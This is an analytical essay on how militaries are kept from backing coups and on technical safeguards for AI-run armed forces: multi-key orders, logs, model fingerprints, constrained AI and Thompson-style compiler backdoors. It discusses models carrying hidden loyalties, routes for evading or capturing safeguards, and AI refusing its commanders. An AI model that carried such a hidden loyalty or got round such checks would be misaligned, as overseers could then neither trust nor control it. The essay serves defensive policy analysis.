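Huntington's answer was yes, provided that politicians keep their side of the bargain. Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, replied in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional pride can also push officers into politics, and he described three ways this happens:

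- Officers may come to see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in office. They can then decide that the government is harming the state.
- As experts, they may insist that only they can judge the army's size, equipment and recruitment, and resist a government that overrules them.
- They may resent being used as policemen against the government's domestic opponents.

Finer thought soldiers needed a separate belief in civilian supremacy, which professional training doesn't automatically instill. He also thought the public did much to keep the military obedient, because officers know that where citizens are strongly attached to their civilian institutions, a junta will struggle to get its rule accepted.

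His argument raises a problem for anyone who wants loyal soldiers to stop a self-coup. An officer who distinguishes the state from the government can refuse to close parliament for a president, and an officer who dislikes police work may refuse to fire on protesters. But the same distinction lets a general overthrow an elected president and claim to be protecting the nation. A loyal military culture has to teach officers to refuse such orders without teaching them that they may remove a government, and the difference can be difficult to see in a crisis.

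Chile seemed to have built a loyal military culture. German instructors had shaped its army since the 1880s. Officers intervened in politics in the 1920s and early 1930s, but then stayed out of government for four decades. In 1970 the army's commander, General René Schneider, said publicly that the army would respect the constitutional procedure for choosing a president, even if the winner was the socialist Salvador Allende. That October, plotters who wanted the army to block Allende fatally shot Schneider while trying to kidnap him. The murder backfired, and Allende took office.

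Schneider's successor, General Carlos Prats, held the same view. In June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, and Prats led loyal troops against it. The revolt was over within hours. By then Chile had severe inflation, strikes and street violence. On 22 August the Chamber of Deputies passed a resolution that accused the government of breaking the constitution and called on the military men in the cabinet to help end the violations. In the same week, officers' wives demonstrated outside Prats's house. He asked his generals to declare their support, but too few did. He resigned and recommended General Augusto Pinochet, whom he believed to be loyal, as his replacement.

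The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September. That day, an admiral and a police general who backed the coup pushed aside the lawful heads of the navy and the national police. Pinochet ruled until 1990.

Huntington's defenders can point out that Chile's politicians had already broken their side of the bargain by bringing generals into the cabinet and appealing to them in a political quarrel. *Collections* makes the civilian side explicit in the American case, where the military keeps out of domestic politics and civilians agree not to use it there. But a restraint that works only while politicians behave well is of limited use in a constitutional crisis. Finer's explanation also fits the facts better, because the plotters remained professionals and justified what they did as a duty to the nation.

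Chile also shows how little of an army's culture someone has to change for its loyalty to fail. Most of the soldiers who obeyed Prats in June were still in the army in September, but different people were giving the orders, and officers expected different things of one another.

### How rulers capture an army

A ruler can change those expectations deliberately. *Coup-Proofing* (James Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the governments of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves from their own soldiers. They gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives and members of trusted religious or ethnic groups. They built a second armed force beside the regular army, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and each other. They also spent enough money to keep all these people content. These steps all use ordinary government powers, such as appointing officers and setting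 budgets.

Haiti under the Duvalier family was a cruder example. Its forces protected the president but were not loyal to a constitution by any reasonable standard. According to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, François Duvalier destroyed the regular forces' ability to organise themselves, and commanders went into exile. Three coastguard ships shelled the palace in April 1970 but failed to set off a wider revolt. Their 118 crewmen sailed to the American base at Guantanamo Bay, and all but one obtained asylum in the United States. In 1977, under Duvalier's son, the American embassy judged the regular units "impotent as a fighting force" and described special units that took orders directly from the president.

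Parallel security forces make coups less likely to succeed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018), which used data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies, found that parallel forces work mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. But in her later book, De Bruin adds that regular soldiers resent the rival force, and that their resentment can provoke new coup attempts.

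A favoured unit can also turn on its patron, because personal loyalty lasts only while the unit's members think it benefits them. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* recounts that the elite unit that helped Andry Rajoelina into power in 2009 backed the protesters against him in October 2025, forcing him to flee. An article in the Journal of Democracy reports that an elite unit in Benin tried to seize the president and took senior generals hostage when that failed.

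Coup-proofing also weakens an army in battle. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam, and followed Iraq through its war with Iran in the 1980s. Rulers who feared a coup promoted officers for loyalty, limited realistic training, kept decisions at the top and discouraged officers from sharing information. Their armies fought badly as a result. When Saddam Hussein began to fear defeat more than his own generals, he relaxed some of these practices in some Iraqi units, and those units fought much better.

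Filling an army with flatterers makes it fight worse, which discourages leaders with dangerous neighbours from doing it. This deterrent is useful to a democracy, but it may not apply to software. A leader might be able to retrain a fleet of drones to obey him personally without worsening their aim or tactics.

One capture of a military can follow another, as in Turkey. From 2010, prosecutors in the Sledgehammer case tried hundreds of officers for allegedly planning a coup in 2003. Some of the digital documents supposedly from 2003 used fonts that Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. The court still convicted more than 300 officers in 2012. They were acquitted at a retrial in 2015, but by then other men had filled their posts. The Turkish government says that many of these men were followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, and it blames his movement for the coup attempt of July 2016, which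 Gülen denied ordering.

Within two weeks of that failed coup, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government had dismissed 149 generals and admirals, roughly two-fifths of the total. It closed the military academies, put a new university in charge of training officers, moved the gendarmerie to the interior ministry and let the president give orders directly to the service commanders. A government has good reason to remove people who have just attacked it, but the replacements know who appointed them and what happened to their predecessors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a purge has removed plotters or people who might refuse orders.

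### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

Americans have been arguing about a milder version of the same problem. On 21 February 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would also replace the head of the navy, the air force's second-ranking officer, and the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force. These lawyers, the judge advocates general, lead the officers who advise commanders on whether an order is legal.

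The administration argues that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and that he needs senior officers he trusts to carry out the policy voters chose. Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his strategy in Korea, and most scholars of civil-military relations regard the dismissal as a victory for civilian control. Hegseth has also said that earlier leaders cared too much about diversity and too little about fighting, and that he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

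Five former defence secretaries, including James Mattis, who had served under Trump, asked Congress to hold hearings on the removals. They accepted that presidents may remove officers, but saw no good explanation in these cases and suspected that the aim was to weaken legal limits on the president. Other critics worry that if the remaining officers conclude that caution about the law ends careers, they will give less cautious advice and expect the same of their colleagues.

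The quarrel widened on 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video telling soldiers that they can, and must, refuse illegal orders. At the time, the administration was sending National Guard troops into American cities and killing people at sea whom it accused of smuggling drugs. Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The White House complained that the lawmakers had not named any illegal orders, and that encouraging soldiers to doubt their orders in general would damage the chain of command.

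American soldiers have to obey lawful orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an order is presumed lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The lawmakers therefore described the duty correctly, and the administration was right that soldiers can't treat every doubtful order as optional.

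An order that forms part of a self-coup would probably fall between these cases. "Secure the legislature" is not patently illegal, whereas "shoot the prisoners" is. A colonel who received the first order would want a lawyer's opinion quickly, so removing the top lawyers deserves at least as much attention as removing the chairman. A president has a stronger case for replacing generals he distrusts, since he can hardly run a war with them, than for choosing lawyers because they are willing to agree with him.

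Hegseth censured one of the lawmakers, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the action against Kelly on free-speech grounds. Hegseth said the government would appeal. Serving officers, who have much less protection than a senator, could see both the attempts at punishment and their initial failure. Nobody has shown that the dismissals have led an officer to obey an unlawful order he would otherwise have refused, but evidence would be hard to obtain even if this had happened.

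### How often soldiers refuse unlawful orders

No one has a reliable figure for how often military loyalty fails. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 818 active-duty American soldiers. About four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey illegal orders, and 9 per cent said they would obey any order. The survey is encouraging evidence of what soldiers believe, but much weaker evidence of what they would do at night, with incomplete information, when a commander insists that the order is legal.

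Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how, in July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion in Poland told his men that they were to murder the Jews of Józefów, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out after the shooting began, and Browning estimated that between a tenth and a fifth of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. They faced no serious punishment for refusing. The battalion's men lived under a dictatorship that had spent years telling them to despise their victims, so findings about them cannot simply be applied to a democratic army.

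Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s give cleaner numbers, but their subjects were civilians in a laboratory, not soldiers. He told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In one well-known version, 26 of 40 went to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, 4 of 40 reached that level. The size of the difference supports the idea that people refuse much more readily when they see others refuse.

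Historical records are a poor basis for estimating how often soldiers refuse orders. Soldiers disguise refusals as breakdowns or delays, as French pilots did in Algeria. Commanders who expect a refusal give the order to a different unit or never give it, and historians seldom learn about orders that nobody issued. But dramatic refusals attract more attention than the soldiers around them who obeyed.

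A recorded refusal may also have changed nothing. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial sent him to prison for five years. The 38th Group Army went into Beijing without him, and its soldiers took part in the killings of 3 and 4 June.

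## What keys, logs and constrained AI each guarantee

Nobody can state exactly when soldiers will refuse an unlawful order, but engineers can describe a technical safeguard more precisely, with a conditional guarantee. The safeguard ensures one particular thing, provided that certain other things stay uncompromised. An attacker who knows these conditions will try to break them first. For example, a door lock keeps out everyone who has no key, provided nobody has copied a key or taken the door off its hinges.

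Most proposals for automated forces draw on six safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Machines act only on orders that carry an authorised signature | Nobody else has obtained the signing key |
| Approval by several key-holders | No group smaller than the required number can get an order carried out | Each person keeps control of his own key |
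| Tamper-evident log | Nobody can alter or delete an old entry without leaving evidence | Someone outside holds an honest record to compare it with |
| Fingerprint of model weights | Any later change to the AI model shows up in a comparison | The comparison uses the model that is actually running |
| Several independent suppliers | One supplier's faults or hidden loyalties affect only its share of the force | The suppliers do not depend on the same AI model or software |
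| Constrained AI | Machines refuse the kinds of order they are built to refuse | The training worked, nobody has undone it, and the machine recognises the order for what it is |

A further condition applies to all six, which is that nobody has tampered with the software that performs the checks.

### Signatures and shared keys

A commander signs an order digitally with a private key, which is a long secret number. Each machine holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't produce them. If anyone changes a word of the order, the signature check fails. Orders also need a serial number or an expiry time, or an enemy could record a genuine order and resend it later.

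Digital signatures prevent forgery without relying on anyone to stay alert. But a valid signature proves only that someone used the commander's key. It isn't evidence that the order is lawful or that the commander signed it freely. In a self-coup, signatures can help the president, because officers who want to stall often ask whether an order really came from him, and a signature settles that at once. But it also leaves evidence that he will find hard to deny later.

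Engineers can also require several signatures. Under a four-of-seven rule, the machines carry out an order only after four of seven designated people have signed it. If four refuse, only three can sign, so the order fails. In general, if an order needs *k* of *n* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it.

If each of the seven key-holders has a one-in-five chance of approving an unlawful order, independently of the others, the chance that at least four approve it is about 3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single commander. Requiring all seven to approve would reduce the chance to about one in 78,000, but it would also make lawful orders harder to approve. If each key-holder can be reached nine times out of ten, all seven can be reached less than half the time, whereas at least four can be reached more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the assumption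 of independence, which fails if the same president appointed all seven.

A veto is weaker than a requirement for approval, even when the same people hold it, because machines can carry out an order while the judge who would have vetoed it is asleep. A veto therefore needs a waiting period long enough for someone to wake the judge, brief her and record her answer. Commanders will want to waive the wait in emergencies, but people carrying out a self-coup usually claim there is an emergency and could use the waiver to avoid the veto.

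The need for speed pushes armed forces from having humans approve actions towards having humans only veto them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine in which the American military envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but according to the doctrine, faster warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

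That argument is strong for shooting down missiles but weak for sending troops into a capital. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* gives the example of warships with the Aegis defence system, whose commanders choose a programme for the threats they expect and let the system work within it instead of approving every interception. Key-holders could likewise approve a mission in advance and leave individual shots to the machines. Deployments at home seldom depend on seconds, so requiring slow approval for them would do little to weaken a country in a foreign war.

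### Logs and the people who read them

Tamper-evident logs rely on fingerprints (hashes), which are short numbers that a computer calculates from files. Changing a single character produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same number. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider could recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide the change, so outsiders need to keep their own copy of a recent fingerprint for comparison.

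Even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was never made or was false from the start. If a commander gives an order by telephone and a technician carries it out by hand, the log may contain no record of it.

The bigger limitation is that a log only reveals misuse. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached a particular output, from accountability, a moral and legal condition in which a human must answer for the consequences. Filler thinks AI can improve traceability because it can record the information a commander had and the options he rejected more objectively than people remember them. The record then supplies the evidence for holding him to account.

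But somebody still has to hold commanders accountable. Filler's model is the US Navy, where superiors relieve a captain after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed a more technical version, described by the Lieber Institute. Commanders would assign weights to the considerations in the law of war, and a log would record them, so that accountability follows "the commander who set the weights". This would work well for a brigadier, who has superiors. If the president set the weights, only legislators, courts or voters could hold him accountable, and in a self-coup he would be trying to escape their control.

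Khachatryan, writing on the law of war, wants tamper-resistant records of every input and decision so that investigators can reconstruct failures and learn from them. Logs suit that purpose because an army that bombs the wrong building can avoid repeating the mistake on later missions. But a coup may be over before anyone reads the log. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging and review, but concede that later review helps much only when someone would need many bad responses from an AI system to do harm. In a military system, one bad response could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

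A log can still deter, as harsher punishment does, but it matters little to a plotter who is sure that he will succeed.

### Fingerprints of models and a choice of suppliers

An AI model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set during training. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking that the weights still match it. This would reveal whether anyone had secretly swapped the model for a more obedient one. If the machines are also built not to start when the fingerprints differ, the check prevents the swapped model from running.

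A matching fingerprint shows that a model's weights have not changed. It does not show whether somebody had already given the model a hidden loyalty, which would take an audit of the model itself to find, or whether someone has since changed the instructions or software around the weights. Every legitimate update also produces a new fingerprint, so someone must have the authority to approve updates.

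It is also hard to verify which model a distant drone is running, because a compromised drone could report the old model's fingerprint. Two related papers propose a hardware solution, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure device attached to an AI chip checks or limits what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests, as one of the more speculative uses, that such devices could verify which behaviour constraints a military system carries. It acknowledges that confirming the device is integrated into the weapon is a difficult problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds in a footnote that whoever controls a largely AI-based military has de facto control of the country, so strong hardware guarantees could help secure democratic, civilian control. The hardware would make rules harder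 to evade, but someone would still have to choose them.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from an undetected hidden loyalty. If three companies each provide a third of a drone fleet and one has corrupted its models, the other two-thirds should be unaffected. Davidson and colleagues point out that this protection disappears if all three companies use AI from the same project to design or pilot their drones, since the whole fleet could then share one hidden loyalty.

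But the uncorrupted machines stop a coup only if they oppose the corrupted ones, so somebody has to be able to order them to act.

Having several suppliers can also weaken refusals. If models are easy to exchange, a president whose drones refuse an order can switch to another company's model, so the order is blocked only if every available model refuses it.

### What constrained AI adds

Keys, logs and fingerprints check who gave an order or whether someone has changed a file. Constrained AI responds to the content of the order, and it is the closest technical equivalent of a soldier who refuses. It can prevent misuse without anyone else having to act.

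*‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a drone deep behind enemy lines that detects women and children near its target. The drone can't contact its operator, so it has to call off the mission itself. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, which implies that they should be able to. But governments promise that humans will control military AI, and a machine that can refuse its commander's orders seems to break that promise.

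The conflict is real, but refusing to use force is much safer than choosing to use it. When a machine refuses to move, its commander loses one option but can still look for another way to carry out the mission. Refusal is more dangerous when machines wrongly reject a lawful order and the country has no other way to defend itself.

A geofence is a simple constraint that keeps machines out of an area marked on a map without requiring them to understand the law. It relies on the map and a position signal, so someone who can edit the map or fake the signal can get round it. Law-following AI is constrained by the laws that would bind a human in its place. It could handle cases that no map covers, but it has to judge facts and legal arguments that its commander may have invented.

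### An order to surround a parliament

Suppose a president has lost an election, and parliament is due to confirm the result in the morning. At ten the night before, he orders an automated brigade to surround the parliament building and let nobody in, citing a bomb threat. The machines can be there in twenty minutes.

The signature is genuine, so the machines accept the order. The models' fingerprints match because nobody has altered the models. The brigade's drones come from three suppliers, but none contains a hidden loyalty, and the order doesn't depend on one because it comes from their lawful commander.

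A four-of-seven rule stops the order if it applies and at least four of the seven key-holders refuse. If only attacks require approval, the president's staff may try to avoid the rule by classifying the operation as protection. A rule that covers any movement of armed machines in the capital would be harder to avoid. The key-holders would have to ask about the bomb threat. They might be deceived too, but they could at least telephone the speaker of parliament.

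If a court has only a veto, its judges have twenty minutes to learn of the order and agree to block it. A mandatory twelve-hour delay would give them until ten the next morning, and parliament could meet before then.

The log records the president's name, the time and the exact wording of the order. If it also sends a copy to a parliamentary committee, the members can learn within seconds what is coming. They can then call the press, or hurry to the chamber and vote, as the South Korean lawmakers did. If nobody reads the copy in time, the log can still serve as evidence, but only if the president loses and is put on trial.

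Whether constrained AI stops an order to surround parliament and keep legislators out depends on the constraint. A ban on firing at citizens would not stop it, because the machines can surround the building without firing. A geofence round the parliament would stop it, but would also keep the machines away during a real attack on the building. Law-following AI might refuse the order because soldiers have no right to keep legislators out of their chamber. But it might obey if a bomb threat were given as the reason for closing the building for a few hours, as many honest soldiers would.

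### Forethought's programme

Davidson and colleagues gave the fullest statement of how these safeguards might fit together in their 2025 report for Forethought. They stress their uncertainty about which rules would work best. Their main proposals for military AI are:

- No single person should be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup.
- Large groups of weapons should need approval from several senior officials before an order takes effect. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more of them, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.
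- Several companies should provide the weapons, using AI from several independent projects.
- The AI should refuse illegal orders, and many independent teams should test it in a wide range of scenarios before deployment.
- AI projects should log and review how people use their systems, and share information about high-stakes uses with trusted outsiders, including legislators from all major parties. The systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.
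- Humans should have a remote off-switch that works through fixed code and doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended.

An alternative to joint approval is to keep the ordinary military hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of machines. A general could then assemble a large force only through human subordinates, which keeps some of the restraint that a human army provides. Suppose that 500 drones can seize a capital and no officer commands more than 50. A plotter needs ten officers, and if each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is about 35 per cent. With a limit of 25 drones he needs twenty officers, and the chance falls to 12 per cent. The right limit therefore depends on how few machines can take the capital, rather than on the size of the whole fleet.

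The report also suggests, more speculatively, that fully autonomous weapons should operate at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising. That rule would stop the president's order unless he could make the machines falsely detect foreign drones approaching the parliament. It would also require the country to keep a human army and maintain its culture.

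Whoever controls the off-switch must be as trustworthy as whoever holds the keys. If the president controls it, he can turn off the machines that might have defended parliament.

In response to the worry that leaders will remove the safeguards, Davidson and his co-authors argue that many potential plotters are opportunists. A president who would never spend years dismantling keys and logs might still use a force that was ready to obey him. This argument is plausible, and it is a good reason to build safeguards even if a determined plotter could eventually defeat them.

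### Later versions, and whom they restrain

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) suggests legislation that would put much of this programme into law. It proposes limiting the autonomous force that any one human can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and geofencing. The government would have to keep comprehensive logs as federal records, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. The article notes that contracts currently often require AI companies to retain no data, so the companies can't read the logs independently. The American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time.

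Other designs use similar components to protect the commander's control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a system in which commercial models only analyse and recommend, and the state can replace any of them. The state owns the logs, the constraints, the choice of model versions and the final authorisation of any action. A human must approve every consequential use of force, which guards against machines acting alone. But the paper treats a supplier's restrictions as a threat to the state's authority and doesn't divide that authority among rival branches of government. A president who controls the executive could therefore control every layer of the system.

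The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends a software layer that controls what an autonomous system has authority to do and doesn't depend on understanding how the system works inside. It presents this mainly as a way for commanders to send such systems into battle with confidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes "legal interlocks" that check an AI agent's authority, and calls for an identifiable accountable officer for each function AI performs. Checks like these can stop an impostor or a malfunctioning machine, but a president's order to surround parliament would still meet the requirement for an accountable officer, because the president would be that officer.

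American policy also puts the commander's control first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) tells national security agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors. It also requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has a serious reason for this, since a company that could switch off weapons in wartime would hold unelected power. But the requirement also prevents a supplier from serving as an independent key-holder.

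The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that this places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. That arrangement is much better suited to dealing with misconduct by a subordinate than by the president.

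Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to put the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes working with industry to build and sustain unmanned systems in large numbers. A single headquarters can buy drones for the whole military without giving one person operational command of them all, so the plan doesn't necessarily conflict with Forethought's first rule. Whether it does depends on who can give the drones orders once they are in service and how many other people have to agree.

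## The argument that whoever captures the safeguards inherits the force

Every technical safeguard depends on its custodians. An automated force might have a few dozen of them where a human army had hundreds of thousands of soldiers. An argument against relying on safeguards starts from this fact, and it has four premises:

1. Custodians install and maintain every safeguard.
2. Some group of custodians is able to alter it.
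3. Once they have altered it, the whole force obeys, and nobody else has to consent.
4. Only the custodians' unwillingness stops them from doing this.

If all of these claims are true, safeguards depend on the loyalty that their designers hoped to do without. Capturing the right custodians also gives someone more control than a general gains by winning over the high command, because the general still has to persuade his soldiers. Machines immediately accept orders signed with the captured keys and reject all others as forgeries, so the safeguard would stop even a parliament from calling off its drones.

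*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from AI escaping human control. An automated army would be less powerful than superintelligent AI, but it raises a similar worry because reliable machines make whoever controls them more powerful.

The premises imply only that somebody has to be loyal. A bank with a vault still needs honest staff, but the vault lets it rely on four honest people instead of four hundred. How many people must be loyal, and how loyal they must be, depends on how engineers and legislators arrange the custodians' work.

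### How many people it takes to alter a safeguard

People install and maintain safeguards, and if AI systems took over the routine work, those systems would need custodians too. Some of these people are civilians who work for companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how people inside AI companies have privileged access to models before anyone else can use them, and warn that this could contribute to a build-up of power that nobody outside detects. Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the greatest insider threat, because they may have, or demand, permissions that would let them insert a hidden loyalty.

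One remedy is to divide the work. Davidson and colleagues suggest that separate teams could write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data, and train the model, so that nobody controls every stage. Several people would review all the code, though two of them could still conspire. For a centralised AI project, they also suggest requiring the legislature to approve appointments to the top posts and removals from them. A president then could not quietly replace a custodian who had refused him. On a larger scale, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

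Dispersing control over a safeguard increases the number of people needed to alter it, but some group can always do so, because people who can repair a system can also change it. An estimate of the smallest group that could control the force therefore has to consider who could change a safeguard as well as who could approve an order.

Engineers could also build a rule into hardware so that changing it requires opening each machine. If 20 technicians had to alter 10,000 drones at half an hour per drone, the job would take 250 hours, or about a month of eight-hour days, and any of the technicians might reveal the plot. But a plotter who needs only 500 drones to seize the capital could have them ready in twelve and a half hours. The designers' mistakes would also be as hard to change as the rule itself, so armed forces will want an override, and whoever holds it becomes a custodian of the safeguard.

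### Tools that someone else built

Even honest custodians may be looking after a safeguard that somebody else has already corrupted. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler can plant a hidden weakness in another program and pass the corruption on to new versions of itself. Someone could then read all the source code and find nothing wrong. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

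No army writes all of its own code, let alone makes its own chips. Thompson expected such flaws to be harder to find the closer they were to the hardware, which weakens the case for moving rules into chips to avoid relying on custodians. His argument also implies that the custodians include people missing from the organisation chart, such as those who wrote the compilers, perhaps years before the force existed.

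Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a practical test. In the simplest case, the tester uses a second compiler from an independent source to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to translate the same code again. If the final product matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large, widely used GCC.

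The second compiler can have faults, provided they don't affect the test. To beat the test, a plotter would have to corrupt two unrelated tools in compatible ways, without knowing which second tool the tester will choose. Wheeler suggests that organisations many people trust could run the test and publish the fingerprints of programs that pass, so most users would not have to run it themselves. These organisations could check secret software without releasing its source code, so a legislature could employ its own testers, separate from the army's.

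The test has limits that matter for weapons. It shows that a program matches its source code, but a malicious programmer can write source code that looks innocent. Wheeler thinks chips are much harder to check than software. Real chips have small, harmless defects that make comparison difficult, and manufacturers often keep the final layouts secret even from the designers. Testers would also have to examine each chip separately, since one good chip doesn't guarantee the next. AI model weights have no readable source code for comparison, so Wheeler's method can protect the software around a model but not the model itself.

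Engineers have drawn different lessons from Thompson's lecture. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, concluded from it that people should treat important computer systems as fundamentally untrustworthy and guard them with independent technical and procedural limits. Thompson himself put more weight on people. The summary printed under his title suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that the software is clean. He ended by asking for a social norm that would attach the same stigma to breaking into a computer as to breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the neighbour left the door unlocked.

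### Nine keys and one administrator

An invented example shows how a strong safeguard can have weak custodians. Suppose the drones move only if five of nine key-holders approve. Each key-holder independently has a one-in-ten chance of being corruptible, meaning willing to help a plotter who approached him. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so the chance that exactly five are corruptible is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 0.083 per cent. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives a chance of about 0.09 per cent, or roughly one in 1,100, that at least five are corruptible.

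If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one official appoints all nine and picks people who will do as he asks, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or about 2.1 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the appointments.

Suppose also that an administrator can replace the lock, and that he too has a one-in-ten chance of being corruptible. The system is safe only if the keys are secure and the administrator is incorruptible, so the risk is 1 − 0.979 × 0.9, or about 12 per cent. That is slightly higher than the risk of trusting a single commander with no administrator.

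| Arrangement | Chance that a plotter could find enough helpers |
|---|---|
| One commander, no administrator | 10% |
| Five of nine independent key-holders | 0.09% |
| The same, with a 2% chance that one official appoints them all | 2.1% |
| The same, with an administrator who can replace the lock | 11.9% |
| The same, but with seven of nine keys needed | 11.8% |
| Five of nine keys, and two independent administrators who must both agree to replace the lock | 3.1% |
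| Five of nine keys, and an administrator who needs five key-holders' approval to replace the lock | 2.1% |

Raising the number of keys from five to seven hardly helps when a single administrator can change the lock, because a plotter would go to the administrator instead. Adding a second administrator helps a great deal. Changing a lock should therefore require at least as many independent people as opening it.

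These figures give the chance that a plotter could find enough helpers if he tried, which is higher than the chance of a coup. But they cover only one set of people, and if three administrators hold the post in succession, the chance that at least one is corruptible is 27 per cent.

A real system with a five-of-nine rule failed in 2022 because its key-holders were not independent. On the Ronin Network, which handled cryptocurrency for the online game Axie Infinity, five of the nine validators (the computers holding the keys) had to approve each deposit or withdrawal (Fortune, 2022). Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. An organisation called Axie DAO ran another, but it had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period, and nobody had withdrawn the permission. Breaking into Sky Mavis was therefore enough to get five signatures, and on 23 March attackers used stolen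 keys to control all five validators. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the loss at roughly $625 million.

If one organisation holds four of the nine keys in the example, and a single failure there exposes all four, the chance of losing five keys rises from 0.09 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

The Ronin attack also shows that a safeguard can fail without its custodians' cooperation, since the thieves stole the keys. The capture argument is therefore too optimistic in assuming that custodians can keep a safeguard intact by refusing to cooperate.

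No one noticed the theft for six days. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the operators discovered it only when a user reported that he couldn't withdraw his money, even though the two large withdrawals had been on a public, tamper-evident ledger the whole time. Ronin's *Back to Building*, a later post-mortem, reported that the company was restoring users' funds, but a country that lost control of its army would have no such remedy.

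### Whether the whole force obeys

A plotter gets the whole force through its custodians only if one set of custodians looks after all of it. If three suppliers each maintain their own keys, software and models, capturing one of them yields a third of the drones. How much this protects a government depends on how many drones a coup needs. Suppose a plotter has an independent one-in-ten chance of being able to capture each supplier:

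- If he needs all three, his chance is 0.1 per cent.
- If he needs any two, it is 2.8 per cent.
- If he needs only one, it is 27 per cent.

If a third of the fleet is enough for a coup, as it could be if the other drones stay idle, splitting the fleet among three suppliers is more dangerous than relying on one, because a plotter has three suppliers to try to capture. Dividing the fleet helps only if each share is too small for a coup or if somebody can order the other drones to resist.

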